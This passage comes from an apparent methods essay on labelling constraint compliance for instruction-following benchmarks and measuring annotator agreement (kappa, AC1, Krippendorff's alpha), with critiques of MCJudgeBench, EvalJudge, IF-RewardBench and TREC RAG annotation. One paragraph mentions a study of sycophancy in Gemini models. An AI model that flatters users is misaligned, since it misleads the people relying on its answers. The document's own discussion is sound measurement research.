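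When a user asks for a number of separate items, however, the label "partial" can fit. Nine hotel reviews out of ten are most of what the user wanted. A guideline should still set a minimum for "partial", since one review out of ten is also part of the request.

Annotators need a shared tolerance for approximate numbers. One ComplexBench instruction asks for an article of around 500 words, and two careful annotators could easily disagree about whether 430 is close enough. A project might allow 10% either way, but the exact figure matters less than setting it before anyone sees the responses.

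Constraints that use the word "every" are harder to label. Suppose every sentence of a story must be in the present tense, and one sentence out of ten is in the past. ComplexBench's evaluation prompt requires a "no" unless every relevant object complies. Under MCJudgeBench's definitions, the nine compliant sentences seem to be clear evidence for a "partial" label.

But in the same benchmark, the fox response gets a gold label of no for the ban on "e", even though one of its two sentences has no "e". "Every sentence must avoid the letter e" and "no sentence may contain the letter e" mean the same thing, so a response shouldn't get a partial for one and a no for the other. The simplest consistent rule is that one exception breaks the constraint under either wording. This rule gives a response with one exception the same label as a response with ten, so annotators should also record the number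 of exceptions.

### Tone, persona and other vague qualities

People often disagree about qualities that have no clear threshold. In their work on images, Cho and colleagues found that human raters disagreed over whether a painting was "highly detailed". They separate such subjective questions from ones that need specialist knowledge, such as whether an image is in the style of Studio Ghibli. A better-informed annotator may be able to settle the Ghibli question, but more knowledge wouldn't help much with "highly detailed" because the raters lack a shared standard.

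A guideline might set a standard by listing visible signs, such as the absence of slang and contractions in formal writing. These signs make labels more consistent, but they can replace what the user asked for. A letter can avoid every contraction and still be insulting. *RubricArmor*'s judge prompt also forbids adding requirements that the criterion doesn't state. The signs are therefore safer as illustrations than as new constraints.

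Worked cases are often even more useful. *CompOrca* (2026), which labels whether responses comply with requests, gave its two annotators a table of 13 recurring cases, each with a fixed instruction. For instance, a warning followed by a genuine attempt counts as compliance, but a disclaimer about the model's abilities with nothing after it doesn't. If a response is cut off, annotators judge what they can see.

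A similar table for personas could include a response that greets the user as a pirate and then continues with three paragraphs of ordinary prose. "Partial" seems right for that response, since the persona is clearly present but lapses. A response that stays in character except for one modern word probably deserves a "yes". Annotators will still have to judge cases between these, but they can compare them with the same two examples.

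### Which part of the response counts

A 100-word limit on an email could include or exclude the subject line, the greeting and the signature. If the body has 96 words and the greeting and signature add seven, the label depends on which parts count.

ComplexBench's prompt for extracting the relevant passage sets rules for some common cases. The "beginning" generally means the first sentence and the "ending" the last. If the passage doesn't exist, the model outputs "None". Human annotators can use the same rules, whether or not a judge later sees only the selected passage.

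It can also be unclear what a constraint excludes. Cho and colleagues describe a prompt for a picture of a sign that says "no dogs". When asked whether the sign in the generated image said this, a model answered yes but people answered no, apparently because they took the question to mean that the sign should say *only* "no dogs". An annotator's guide should specify whether extra text breaks such a constraint.

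A constraint should cover the part of the response that the instruction names. If the instruction names no part, the whole response is a reasonable default. For example, if an email's 103 total words exceed the limit but its body doesn't, the email gets a no when the instruction limits "the email" and a yes when it limits only the body.

### When the constraint list is wrong

A constraint can also misstate the instruction it came from. ComplexBench's *Mona Lisa* instruction allows a description of up to 100 words, but the question requires fewer than 100, so a description of exactly 100 words follows the instruction but fails the question. Another item sets a limit of 200 characters, but the published rule accepts only lengths below 200.

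The English question for the item on special drawing rights has a similar error. The instruction requires an article of at least 300 characters, and the rule accepts 300, but the question asks whether the article is over 300. Few responses land exactly on a boundary, so these errors probably affect few labels. A list that drops a condition or adds a demand could cause many more wrong labels.

For IF-RewardBench, annotators checked and corrected every constraint list by hand. *IF-CRITIC* (2025) tries to prevent errors earlier by requiring the model that writes the list to copy each constraint word for word from the instruction. Copying rules out faulty paraphrases, but it can produce fragments. For example, "Of no more than 50 characters" is copied exactly from the age-rating instruction, but a judge given only those words couldn't determine what the limit applies to. *Rethinking Rubric Generation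 for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* instead asks that each criterion contain everything needed to check it. A self-contained constraint with the original wording attached would serve both aims.

If annotators find a mismatch between a constraint and the instruction after labelling has started, they should correct the constraint and relabel every response against it. Labelling some responses by the instruction and others by the faulty constraint would be worse than using either one throughout.

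### A short decision procedure

The steps below are the author's synthesis of these rules, not a published protocol.

1. Compare the constraint with the instruction, and correct the constraint if they differ.
2. Find the part of the response that the constraint covers. If required text is missing, label no and note the omission that caused it. If the text was optional, label yes.
3. If the constraint has two readings, work out the label under each. If the labels differ, refer the wording to whoever maintains the guideline.
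4. Count or look up anything that could settle a doubt. Flag the item for a second annotator if the doubt remains.
5. Label no for any breach of a maximum, a ban or an "every". Use partial when a response delivers some of several requested things, or when it shows a quality only in part by the guideline's examples.

Suppose a user asks for a camping list of at least eight items, with the weight of each in grams. The response lists seven items, with six weights in grams and the tent's as "2 kg". The constraint on the number of items gets a partial because the response supplies seven of the eight. The constraint on weights applies only to the items listed, so the missing eighth item doesn't count against it, but it gets a no because the tent's weight is in kilograms.

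Suppose a company asks for a friendly reply to a customer, with the amount of any refund in the first line, and the response offers no refund. The constraint list includes the question "Does the first line state the refund amount?" The literal answer is no, but the question omits the condition "if a refund is offered." Step 1 restores that condition, and the answer in step 2 is then yes, because the instruction never required a refund.

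The friendly tone constraint is harder to label. The reply opens by thanking the customer warmly but ends, "This decision is final." If the guideline includes a similar case, the annotator can follow it. Otherwise, one careful annotator might choose "yes" and another "partial", and the procedure provides no way to decide which is right.

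## What agreement between annotators measures and what it leaves open

Researchers have several people label the same constraints separately, using the same guideline, and count how often their labels match. For many benchmarks, this count, usually adjusted for chance, is the main published evidence that the gold labels are sound.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose Ana and Ben each label the same 100 constraints yes or no. Their raw agreement is

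A_o = (constraints they label alike) ÷ (all constraints)

Some of that agreement would occur even if neither annotator read the responses. Two people picking labels at random agree half the time when there are two labels and a third of the time when there are three. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, note that raw agreement therefore favours schemes with fewer labels. Raw agreement on a yes/no benchmark isn't comparable with raw agreement on a benchmark that also has a "partial" label.

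Chance agreement also depends on how common each label is. Cohen's kappa estimates it from the labels that the two people actually used. If Ana says yes to 90% of the constraints and Ben says yes to 80%, and their choices are unrelated, both will say yes to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Adding up these products for every label k gives the expected agreement:

A_e = sum over k of (Ana's share of k) × (Ben's share of k)

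The most they could achieve beyond chance is 1 − A_e, and what they did achieve is A_o − A_e. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

κ = (A_o − A_e) ÷ (1 − A_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

### The same raw agreement with two different kappas

In the first of these invented sets of 100 constraints, half the labels are yes.

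| Even mix | Ben: yes | Ben: no |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: yes | 45 | 5 |
| Ana: no | 5 | 45 |

In the second, 90% of the labels are yes.

| Mostly yes | Ben: yes | Ben: no |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: yes | 85 | 5 |
| Ana: no | 5 | 5 |

Ana and Ben disagree on ten constraints in each set, so raw agreement is 0.90 both times. With the even mix, expected agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. In the mostly-yes set, expected agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18 = 0.44. If they had the same ten disagreements but all 90 agreements were on yes, kappa would be −0.05.

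This is the prevalence effect, which Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990 as a paradox because agreement can be high while kappa is low. It appears often in work on AI judges. For example, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports high overlap between judges alongside coefficients near or below zero.

Artstein and Poesio think the low value is justified because reliability means that annotators can tell the labels apart. When nearly every label is a yes, two people can agree most of the time without being able to do this, so their reliability should be judged by whether they agree on the rare label.

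That can be measured directly. Agreement on a single label k is

2 × (constraints both label k) ÷ (Ana's count of k + Ben's count of k)

This is the F1 score from the first section, with Ben as the judge and Ana's labels as the standard. Agreement on no is 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90 in the even set and 10 ÷ 20 = 0.50 in the mostly-yes set. When one label is rare and the annotators use it equally often, kappa is close to their agreement on that label, as Artstein and Poesio show algebraically. In the mostly-yes set, kappa is 0.44 and agreement on no is 0.50.

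Some researchers avoid kappa when labels are very uneven. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out for that reason and favours raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. PABAK assumes that every label is equally likely by chance, while AC1's estimate of chance agreement falls as the labels become more uneven. PABAK is 0.80 in both the even set and the mostly-yes set, but AC1 is higher in the mostly-yes set, at 0.88.

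In one of the paper's validation sets, annotators agreed on 49 of 50 items. If those 49 shared answers were all the same, kappa would be exactly zero, which is a poor summary of one disagreement in 50. But the zero would also be a sign that the sample can't test whether the annotators recognise the other answer. Gold labels for judges are mainly used to identify failures, so kappa's sensitivity to rare labels is useful here, and agreement on each label is even more useful.

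The choice between kappa and AC1 matters much less when the sample has a more even mix of labels. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which checks AI summaries of mental health records, compares a judge with an annotator on whether each summary contains any error. About 35% of the summaries do, and at that rate kappa and AC1 no longer diverge.

### More annotators and ordered labels

With three annotators, some constraints get two matching labels and one different one. Fleiss' kappa therefore counts the pairs of annotators who agree on each constraint. If all three agree, the constraint scores 1. If two agree, one of the three pairs matches, so it scores 1/3. If all three differ, it scores 0. The average of these scores is A_o.

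Expected agreement comes from everyone's labels pooled together:

A_e = sum over k of (pooled share of k)²

Cohen's version keeps each person's habits separate. The two approaches usually give very close results, but Artstein and Poesio recommend the pooled one when a small shared sample is used to judge the reliability of a larger set that single annotators labelled. The reader of such a set needs to know how well any two people following these rules would agree, so Ana's and Ben's particular habits matter less.

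Both versions treat every disagreement as equally bad. With yes, partial and no, that seems too blunt, since yes against no is a wider gap than yes against partial. Weighted kappa gives each pair of labels a penalty, for example 0 for a match, 0.5 for neighbouring labels and 1 for yes against no. It then compares the average penalty observed, D_o, with the average expected by chance, D_e:

κ_w = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e

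If every disagreement has a penalty of 1, this is just Cohen's kappa.

The penalties should depend on how people will use the labels. For a benchmark such as ComplexBench, which counts anything short of full compliance as a no, the penalty would be 0 when annotators split between partial and no, and 1 when they split between yes and partial. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, recommend stating the weights and publishing the full three-by-three table so that readers can apply their own weights.

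Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 − D_o ÷ D_e, but takes its expected disagreement from the pooled labels. It accepts any number of annotators and any set of penalties, and it still works when some people skipped some items. A project that spreads responses unevenly over ten annotators would need it. When everyone labels everything and all disagreements count equally, it adds almost nothing to Fleiss' kappa (κ_F):

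α = κ_F + (1 − κ_F) ÷ (number of items × number of annotators)

For a set with 65 items, three annotators and a kappa near 0.88, the difference is less than 0.001.

### What 0.88 means in MCJudgeBench

All three annotators labelled the same 10% of MCJudgeBench. On this subset, Lee and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.8768 and pairwise Cohen's kappas of 0.8121 for the first and second annotators, 0.9286 for the first and third, and 0.8873 for the second and third.

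These figures are good by the usual conventions. A scale common in medicine puts anything above 0.8 in its top band, and language researchers have long treated 0.8 as good reliability and 0.67 as enough for tentative conclusions. But Artstein and Poesio call the choice of threshold "little more than a black art", and Krippendorff, whose earlier book was the source of both thresholds, later described even 0.8 as a low standard.

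The ten per cent of the benchmark that annotators shared is about 14 instructions and 65 constraints. If it has the same mix of labels as the whole, it holds about 55 yes, 7 no and 3 partial. The agreement expected by chance is then about 0.73, and a kappa of 0.88 corresponds to raw agreement of about 0.97. The annotators would have disagreed on three of the 65 constraints, splitting two to one each time.

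Lee and colleagues don't publish the label counts for the shared part, so the real number of disputed constraints could be higher. For example, if only 75% of the labels were yes, about five disputed constraints would give the same kappa. The two lowest pairwise values both involve the second annotator, so that annotator probably accounts for most of the disagreement.

### An annotator who never says partial

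Suppose the first annotator's labels are 55 yes, 7 no and 3 partial. The second annotator agrees on every yes and no, but labels all three partials yes.

| First annotator | Second: yes | Second: partial | Second: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 55 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| partial | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| no | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 58 | 0 | 7 | 65 |

They agree on 62 of 65 constraints, so

A_o = 62/65 = 0.954

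A_e = (55 × 58 + 3 × 0 + 7 × 7) ÷ 65² = 0.767

κ = (0.954 − 0.767) ÷ (1 − 0.767) = 0.80

The two annotators reach the conventional threshold for good reliability although they never once agree on partial. The other coefficients look even better.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 |
| Weighted kappa (penalty of 0.5 for neighbouring labels) | 0.89 |
| PABAK | 0.93 |
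| Gwet's AC1 | 0.95 |
| Agreement on yes | 0.97 |
| Agreement on no | 1.00 |
| Agreement on partial | 0.00 |

Weighted kappa is the natural choice for ordered labels, but it makes this problem harder to see because it counts each missed "partial" label as half a disagreement.

If a third annotator gives the same labels as the first, Fleiss' kappa for the three is 0.87, almost the same as the published 0.88. But the pairwise values would then be 0.80, 1.00 and 0.80, and the published ones are 0.81, 0.93 and 0.89, so this isn't what happened. The example shows one pattern of labels that can produce a kappa of about this size, but the three real annotators may have agreed on every "partial" label in the shared part.

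Overall kappa is a poor guide to which of these is true. If the second annotator had matched all three "partial" labels but marked three of the 55 "yes" constraints as "no", kappa would be 0.85. Two sets with three disagreements each, one with perfect agreement on "partial" and the other with none, would therefore differ in kappa by only 0.05.

Double-labelling all of MCJudgeBench would still yield too few partial labels to test agreement on them reliably. Artstein and Poesio cite Krippendorff's rule that a reliability sample should contain each label often enough for at least five agreements on it by chance. About 5% of the benchmark's labels are partial. Two annotators who used the label at that rate would both choose it by chance about once in 390 constraints, so five such agreements would take roughly 1,960 constraints, three times the size of the benchmark. The 65 constraints that both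 annotators labelled would be expected to produce only 0.17 chance agreements.

Choosing the shared sample by its labels would take less annotation work. After a first pass, a second annotator could label all 98 constraints marked partial or no, mixed with a similar number marked yes, without seeing the first labels. The kappa from this sample wouldn't describe the whole benchmark because the mix is artificial, but the sample would give a usable estimate of how often a second person confirms a partial label.

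### A rough margin of error

Three disputed constraints are also too few to estimate kappa precisely. If annotators dispute three of 65 separate constraints, a 95% interval for the underlying dispute rate is about 1% to 13%. With expected agreement held at its value in the worked example, that interval corresponds to a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.65 to 0.97. The lower end is below even the older threshold for tentative conclusions.

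The true interval is probably wider, because the 65 constraints come from only 14 responses. An annotator can apply one view of a response to several constraints. In the age-rating example, someone who decided that a limit on missing text counts as met would, because of that one decision, disagree with the gold labels on both the length limit and the unemotional tone.

Statisticians allow for this with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance:

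design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of constraints per response and ρ is the correlation between disagreements within a response. Nobody has published ρ for MCJudgeBench. With m at 4.6 and ρ guessed at 0.3, the design effect is about 2.1, so 65 constraints would carry roughly as much information as 31 independent ones.

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend a *cluster bootstrap* instead, which doesn't require guessing ρ. For MCJudgeBench, a researcher would draw 14 responses at random from the 14, with repeats allowed, keep all of each response's constraints, and recalculate kappa. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. They warn that drawing single constraints instead of whole responses makes an estimate look more certain than it is. With only 14 responses, even the cluster bootstrap would be unreliable.

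Some types of constraint barely appear in the shared part. Style constraints make up about 8% of the benchmark, which would be about five of the 65 in the shared part. All three disputes could have been about style. The annotators would then have agreed fully on only two of five judgments of tone and persona, and kappa for the whole sample would still be 0.88.

### Consistent labels can still be wrong

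Artstein and Poesio distinguish reliability, meaning that annotators apply a scheme consistently, from validity, meaning that the scheme captures the truth. High agreement is evidence for reliability. In MCJudgeBench, it supports the claim that these three people could apply the rules consistently to these 14 responses. This is useful to know because the rules for "partial" are short and could easily have led to inconsistent labels.

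Agreement does not establish that labels are valid, because annotators can share a mistake. For example, ComplexBench's *Mona Lisa* question wrongly rules out a description of exactly 100 words. Three annotators who follow it will agree perfectly on such a description, but all three labels will be wrong.

How much agreement shows about correctness depends on whether annotators' errors are independent. With two labels and two equally accurate annotators who make independent errors, 97% agreement implies that each is right about 98.5% of the time. If they make the same errors, they agree 100% of the time, however accurate they are. The agreement figure alone can't distinguish these cases. The same is true for AI judges. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) increased agreement among five judges on one dataset by rewriting the criteria they disagreed on, with no detectable gain in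 agreement with experts.

A low kappa doesn't prove that the labels are bad either. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, 95% of items belong to one category, and two annotators each guess that category 95% of the time. Both choose it for about 90% of the items, and on average 95% of those labels are correct. So at least 86% of all items have a correct label that both annotators chose, even though kappa is about zero.

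It is also unclear how far the agreement would extend to other annotators. Artstein and Poesio summarise Krippendorff's three conditions for a reproducible result: written instructions fixed in advance, stated criteria for choosing the annotators, and annotators who work independently. Lee and colleagues report that their annotators worked independently, and they publish their rules, but they don't say how they chose the annotators or whether they revised the rules along the way. Long-term collaborators may agree because they already know the project's aims, and an outsider could then learn little about the rules from their agreement.

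*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, shows how much agreement can depend on the choice of annotators. Its first version reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 for three "primary" annotators. A later version uses all five raters and reports an average pairwise kappa of 0.58 for whether a response was sycophantic. For scores from 1 to 5, the average falls to 0.21. If that figure is unweighted, some of the fall comes from counting a 4 against a 5 as a complete disagreement. Even so, it suggests that the reliability of yes/no labels may not carry over when a middle label is added.

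### Disagreement that follows a pattern

Annotators can disagree because someone misread a line or clicked the wrong button, or because one of them is consistently more lenient. These two kinds of disagreement can produce the same kappa but have different consequences.

Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, studied how disagreement between annotators affects machine-learning systems trained on their labels. They found that training can tolerate labels with low reliability as long as the disagreement looks like random noise. If the disagreement follows a pattern, the system learns that pattern along with the real ones, and its test scores are higher than they should be. They therefore reject the idea that a kappa of 0.8 guarantees usable data.

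The pattern of annotator errors also matters when testing a judge. If the lenient annotator from the worked example supplied the gold labels, all three partials would be recorded as yes. A judge that made the same three mistakes and no others would match all 65 labels, while a judge that got everything right would match only 62. If the three wrong gold labels had instead been slips on ordinary yes constraints, the fully correct judge would match more labels than the lenient one.

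Artstein and Poesio accept the result but not every conclusion that might be drawn from it. In their view, reliability studies are meant to test whether annotation captures something real, and a system's ability to learn from the labels doesn't establish that, because a learnable pattern could be one annotator's habit. The two positions are largely compatible. Gold labels require at least decent agreement, and anyone using them also has to check where the disagreements fall.

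Comparing Cohen's kappa with its pooled version won't reveal that the annotator never uses the label "partial", because the two values are nearly equal, at 0.802 and 0.801. Cohen's kappa is the higher of the two when annotators use labels at different rates, so the gap between the coefficients is sometimes used as a sign of bias.

The table of labels is much more informative than a single agreement coefficient. If disagreements between yes and partial were random, about half would go each way. But the table needs enough entries, because three disagreements would all go the same way by chance one time in four. In a later chapter on agreement, Artstein argues that a single coefficient can hide differences between annotators and between easy and hard items, and recommends using agreement studies to explore the data as well as to accept or reject a scheme. For a constraint benchmark, this could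 simply mean reading every disputed item and noting which rule the annotators applied differently.

### What the 0.94 in MOSAIC could mean

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* introduces MOSAIC, a benchmark of marketing and business texts with up to 20 constraints each. Two experts gave yes/no verdicts on whether each of 250 responses met one specified constraint, and the paper reports an "inter-human agreement" of 0.94. The AI judge's agreement was 0.82 with one expert and 0.83 with the other.

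The design has two advantages over MCJudgeBench's shared sample. Its sample is almost four times as large, and each verdict concerns a different response, so one odd reading of a response can't produce several disagreements. But the paper doesn't name the coefficient behind the 0.94 or report how many of the 250 verdicts were yes, and what the 0.94 means depends heavily on both.

The judge handles eight of MOSAIC's 21 constraints, such as a consistent tone and no contradictions. It found that the tested models met these about 94% of the time on average and almost never failed some of them. The experts' labels may have had a similar mix of passes and failures.

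| If 0.94 is | Share of yes labels | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 94% | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Kappa | 94% | 0.99 | 0.94 |

In the first row, the experts disagree on 15 of the 250 verdicts and agree only moderately beyond chance. In the last row, they disagree on about two. The middle row is included because the experts may well have found more violations than the judge, which matched each of them only about 82% of the time. The judge's own 94% could therefore be too generous. The published 0.94 is consistent with labels anywhere from mediocre to excellent. MCJudgeBench reports a lower value, 0.88, but names the coefficient.

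### What a label set should report

Rao and Callison-Burch examined 24 papers on AI judges and found that authors often omit information needed to interpret an agreement figure. Most of the eleven items on their checklist were written for comparing an AI judge with people, but several apply equally to comparing annotators with each other.

Naming the agreement statistic is a high priority, and it should ideally be named before the results are in. The plan for *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), which tests AI-written situation reports for humanitarian work, required agreement of at least 0.7 between judges and human labels but didn't specify which statistic to use. All four judges passed on raw agreement, scoring from 0.79 to 0.91, but only one reached 0.7 on kappa. The paper reports both, so readers can see how much the outcome depended on the choice of statistic.

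Authors should also say how they combined agreement across constraints. Rao and Callison-Burch describe two criteria, an easy one that 80% of items meet, with a kappa of 0.9, and a hard one that 5% meet, with a kappa of 0.2. They estimate that pooling all the decisions gives a kappa of about 0.85, while averaging the two kappas gives 0.55. A pooled figure adequately describes the label set as a whole, but readers can learn very little from it about agreement on the hard criterion.

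A constraint on which an annotator gave only one label needs separate treatment. If both annotators always answer yes, expected agreement is 1 and the formula for kappa divides by zero. Rao and Callison-Burch advise listing such constraints with their counts and marking the coefficient as not applicable, instead of dropping them or entering a zero. This would often happen with constraints like MOSAIC's ban on contradictions, which the judge almost never found broken.

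If annotators can answer "cannot tell", researchers must decide how to treat those answers when they measure agreement. Leaving those items out gives the agreement on cases that both annotators felt able to decide, which are probably the easier ones. Counting the answers as "no" combines uncertainty about whether a constraint was met with a judgment that it was not. Keeping "cannot tell" as a separate label preserves the information but requires deciding how far it is from "yes" and from "no". Researchers should report how often annotators gave that answer, whichever option they choose.

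The full table of who gave which label is the most useful item on the checklist and one of the easiest to report. Rao and Callison-Burch ask for it because most single statistics stay the same if the two kinds of error are swapped, so they can't distinguish a strict judge or annotator from a lenient one. For MCJudgeBench, it would take three tables of nine numbers each, and a reader could then check whether any two annotators had agreed on even one "partial" label.

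## Second reviews, arbitration and answers known in advance

After the first round of labelling, annotators disagree on some constraints and have probably agreed on the wrong label for others. Comparing their labels reveals the disagreements, but finding the shared errors requires new evidence, such as another reviewer, a panel of AI judges or a response written to have a particular label.

New evidence helps most when it is independent of both the first labels and the judges that will later be tested against them. Reviewers who can see an earlier label may just agree with it. A review is also less independent when a judge's verdicts determine which labels get a second review.

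### Reviewing the labels that a model disputed

*LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM* (Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalJudge, an early example of a test set for judges whose review was guided partly by models. It is built from real users' requests to AI assistants and has 982 constraints from 294 instructions, with responses by two small open models. The labels are yes or no, and 81.4% are yes.

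Two separate pools of crowd workers labelled every constraint. The workers had to justify each answer briefly, could search the web, and received the response's word and sentence counts. The guidelines warned that workers whose answers were "statistically too different" from other people's might lose access to future tasks. This warning discourages careless work but also gives workers a reason to guess the popular answer to a borderline constraint.

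Ferraz and colleagues then labelled the whole set themselves. They compared the labels from the two crowd pools, GPT-4 and the best version of GPT-4-Turbo, and reviewed every constraint on which the four didn't all agree (28.3% of the set, or about 278 constraints). Their labels after this review are the gold labels.

Kappa between the two crowd pools was only 0.44. The paper also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 across three sets of human labels, but the third set, which the paper calls "Expert", contains the labels after the review. The 0.44 is therefore the better guide to how much people agreed when they worked separately.

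The models added about 111 reviews, by a rough estimate from the published scores. With a kappa of 0.44 and about 81% yes labels, the two pools would have disagreed on roughly 167 constraints. The remaining reviews took place only because a model's label differed from the one both pools had agreed on.

Suppose people label 100 constraints and get ten wrong. A judge makes the same mistake on five of those ten and gets everything else right, so its true accuracy is 95%. It disagrees with the human labels on the other five, and a careful reviewer corrects those five labels. Now 95 labels are correct instead of 90, but the judge matches all 100, while a judge that made no mistakes would match only 95.

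In EvalJudge this effect is probably limited. A majority vote of the three sets of human labels has a kappa of 0.93 with the gold labels, which implies that the two differ on about 21 constraints. In those cases, both crowd pools must have agreed with each other and disagreed with the gold label. The gold labels could have drifted more on the roughly 167 constraints that split the pools, because the label given by Ferraz and colleagues decided those cases. They don't say whether they could see the models' answers while reviewing.

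GPT-4-Turbo's kappa was 0.50 with the majority vote and 0.58 with the gold labels. The increase could have come from drift towards the model's answers or from careful researchers correcting careless crowd workers. Ferraz and colleagues chose GPT-4-Turbo as the standard judge for their benchmark partly because of this test, so it would have been worth checking which explanation was right. They could have done so by reviewing a random sample of the constraints on which all four labels agreed.

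### An inspector who also checks agreed labels

The procedure for IF-RewardBench includes a random check of this kind. Wen and colleagues recruited 22 students and graduates, who had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. Two of them independently judged each response and wrote a short justification for each verdict. An inspector then checked every sample on which the two disagreed and a random third of the rest. The inspector relabelled any discrepancies and discussed them with the annotators until they reached a consensus.

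The random third can reveal errors that both annotators share, and no model influences which labels it covers. Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the agreed labels the inspector changed, a number that would have directly estimated how often two matching labels are wrong.

In the first pass, the two annotators agreed 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. Annotators later compared pairs of responses to the same instruction while rechecking the earlier judgments. At this stage, their judgments matched the final labels 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87.

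The second kappa, 0.87, mainly shows that the reviewers' verdicts seldom differed from the final labels. The reviewers could see the earlier judgments and justifications, and they could correct the labels that their own verdicts were then compared with. The second kappa therefore doesn't measure the same thing as the first, and it is weak evidence of what new annotators would have chosen without help.

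Part of the increase in kappa also comes from a change in the mix of labels. The formula for kappa implies that about 86% of the labels were yes for the first pair of figures and about 74% for the second, which is close to the 74.6% in the finished benchmark. The share probably fell because selecting response pairs removed many instructions with few violations. With the original mix, 95% agreement would have given a kappa of only about 0.79. So roughly 0.08 of the 0.20 increase comes from a more even mix, and the rest from a drop in disagreements from 8% to 5%.

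### Why yes/no labels made some rankings doubtful

At this later stage, annotators compared pairs of responses chosen using the yes/no labels. In each pair, the higher-ranked response had to do better on at least one constraint and worse on none.

| Constraint | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reviews | no (it has two) | no (it has nine) |
| A summary | yes | no |

A ranks above B under the rule, although many users would prefer B. Both responses fail the first constraint, B by one review and A by eight, but the labels don't show this difference. If a partial label were available, B would get it for the reviews, and neither response would rank above the other.

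Wen and colleagues told annotators to remove such pairs because the ranking would otherwise punish a judge for a reasonable preference. They also removed pairs whose responses differed greatly in style, format or writing quality, or whose lower-ranked response was better in these respects. Two annotators checked each pair separately, and it stayed only if both found it correct and unambiguous. They kept 71.2% of the pairs, and the benchmark has 9,145, so they must have dropped about 3,700. The paper doesn't break these down by reason, so it isn't clear how many differed only in severity.

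This filter also removes some labels for single constraints, because the benchmark excludes any response that belongs to no remaining pair, along with all its labels. On average, about seven of the eight responses to each instruction remain. Some of the missing responses never formed a pair, but others may have dropped out because a near miss made their ranking doubtful, and near misses are valuable for testing a judge.

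### How strongly a visible label pulls

The effect of showing reviewers an earlier label depends on how often people follow such labels. The closest evidence for three-level labels comes from TREC, a series of evaluations of search systems supported by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) examines answers in which an AI system cites a source passage for each sentence. NIST's annotators decided whether the passage gave the sentence full, partial or no support.

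The annotators worked from scratch on 22 topics. On another 14, they saw GPT-4o's label first and could keep or change it. The kappas and per-label agreement below are calculated from the published counts.

| | From scratch | After seeing GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label as GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| Kappa with GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Agreement on full support | 0.70 | 0.81 |
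| Agreement on partial support | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Agreement on no support | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Agreement rose most on partial support, as one would expect if people lean on a suggestion when they are least sure. But the two conditions used different topics, so some of the increase may be due to easier material. GPT-4o assigned a similar mix of labels in both conditions, which makes a large difference in the material less likely but doesn't rule it out.

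The annotators saw GPT-4o's labels and changed 28% of them. They chose "no support" for 31% of the sentences, compared with 19% for GPT-4o.

Following the model may also have made some labels more accurate. Thakur and colleagues had another person relabel 537 of the disagreements from scratch. For the sentences that NIST's annotators had also labelled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the first annotator 31%. For the rest, the figures were 52% and 37%. The first annotators had sometimes missed a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. In other cases they seem to have relied on what they already knew about the topic.

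This is good evidence that many of the human labels were wrong, but it comes from one person and covers only disagreements. It therefore could not reveal errors that the annotator and GPT-4o shared, as in the invented example above. The partial label also remains a problem, because GPT-4o sometimes chose it when a passage had the same theme as the sentence but supported none of it. GPT-4o labelled about half of the 537 cases partial, while the new reviewer labelled half of them fully supported. An annotator who defers to GPT-4o on partial support could therefore introduce the same errors into the gold labels.

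*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) gives a cleaner estimate of how much suggestions influence labellers, because it compares labels for the same texts with and without suggestions. Crowd workers assigned themes to 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and nobody took part in more than one condition.

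A majority of the five annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested themes without seeing the suggestions. This rose to between 81% and 87% when annotators could see them, whether or not the screen said that they came from an AI. When the interface highlighted the suggested themes in advance, all five annotators chose 38% of them, up from 8%. The suggestions made people agree more with each other as well as with the model, so high agreement between annotators who saw the same suggestions is weak evidence that they would have agreed without them.

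Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of majority labels to score GPT-4. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although GPT-4's answers were the same in both comparisons. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. The annotators felt more confident with suggestions but didn't work faster.

The crowd workers in this experiment chose among vague themes, so the effect on constraint labels is probably smaller overall. A suggestion is very unlikely to change an annotator's count of the words in an email. But judging whether a letter is fully or only partly formal is much more like the experiment's task, and it would be unwise to show annotators a model's answer first.

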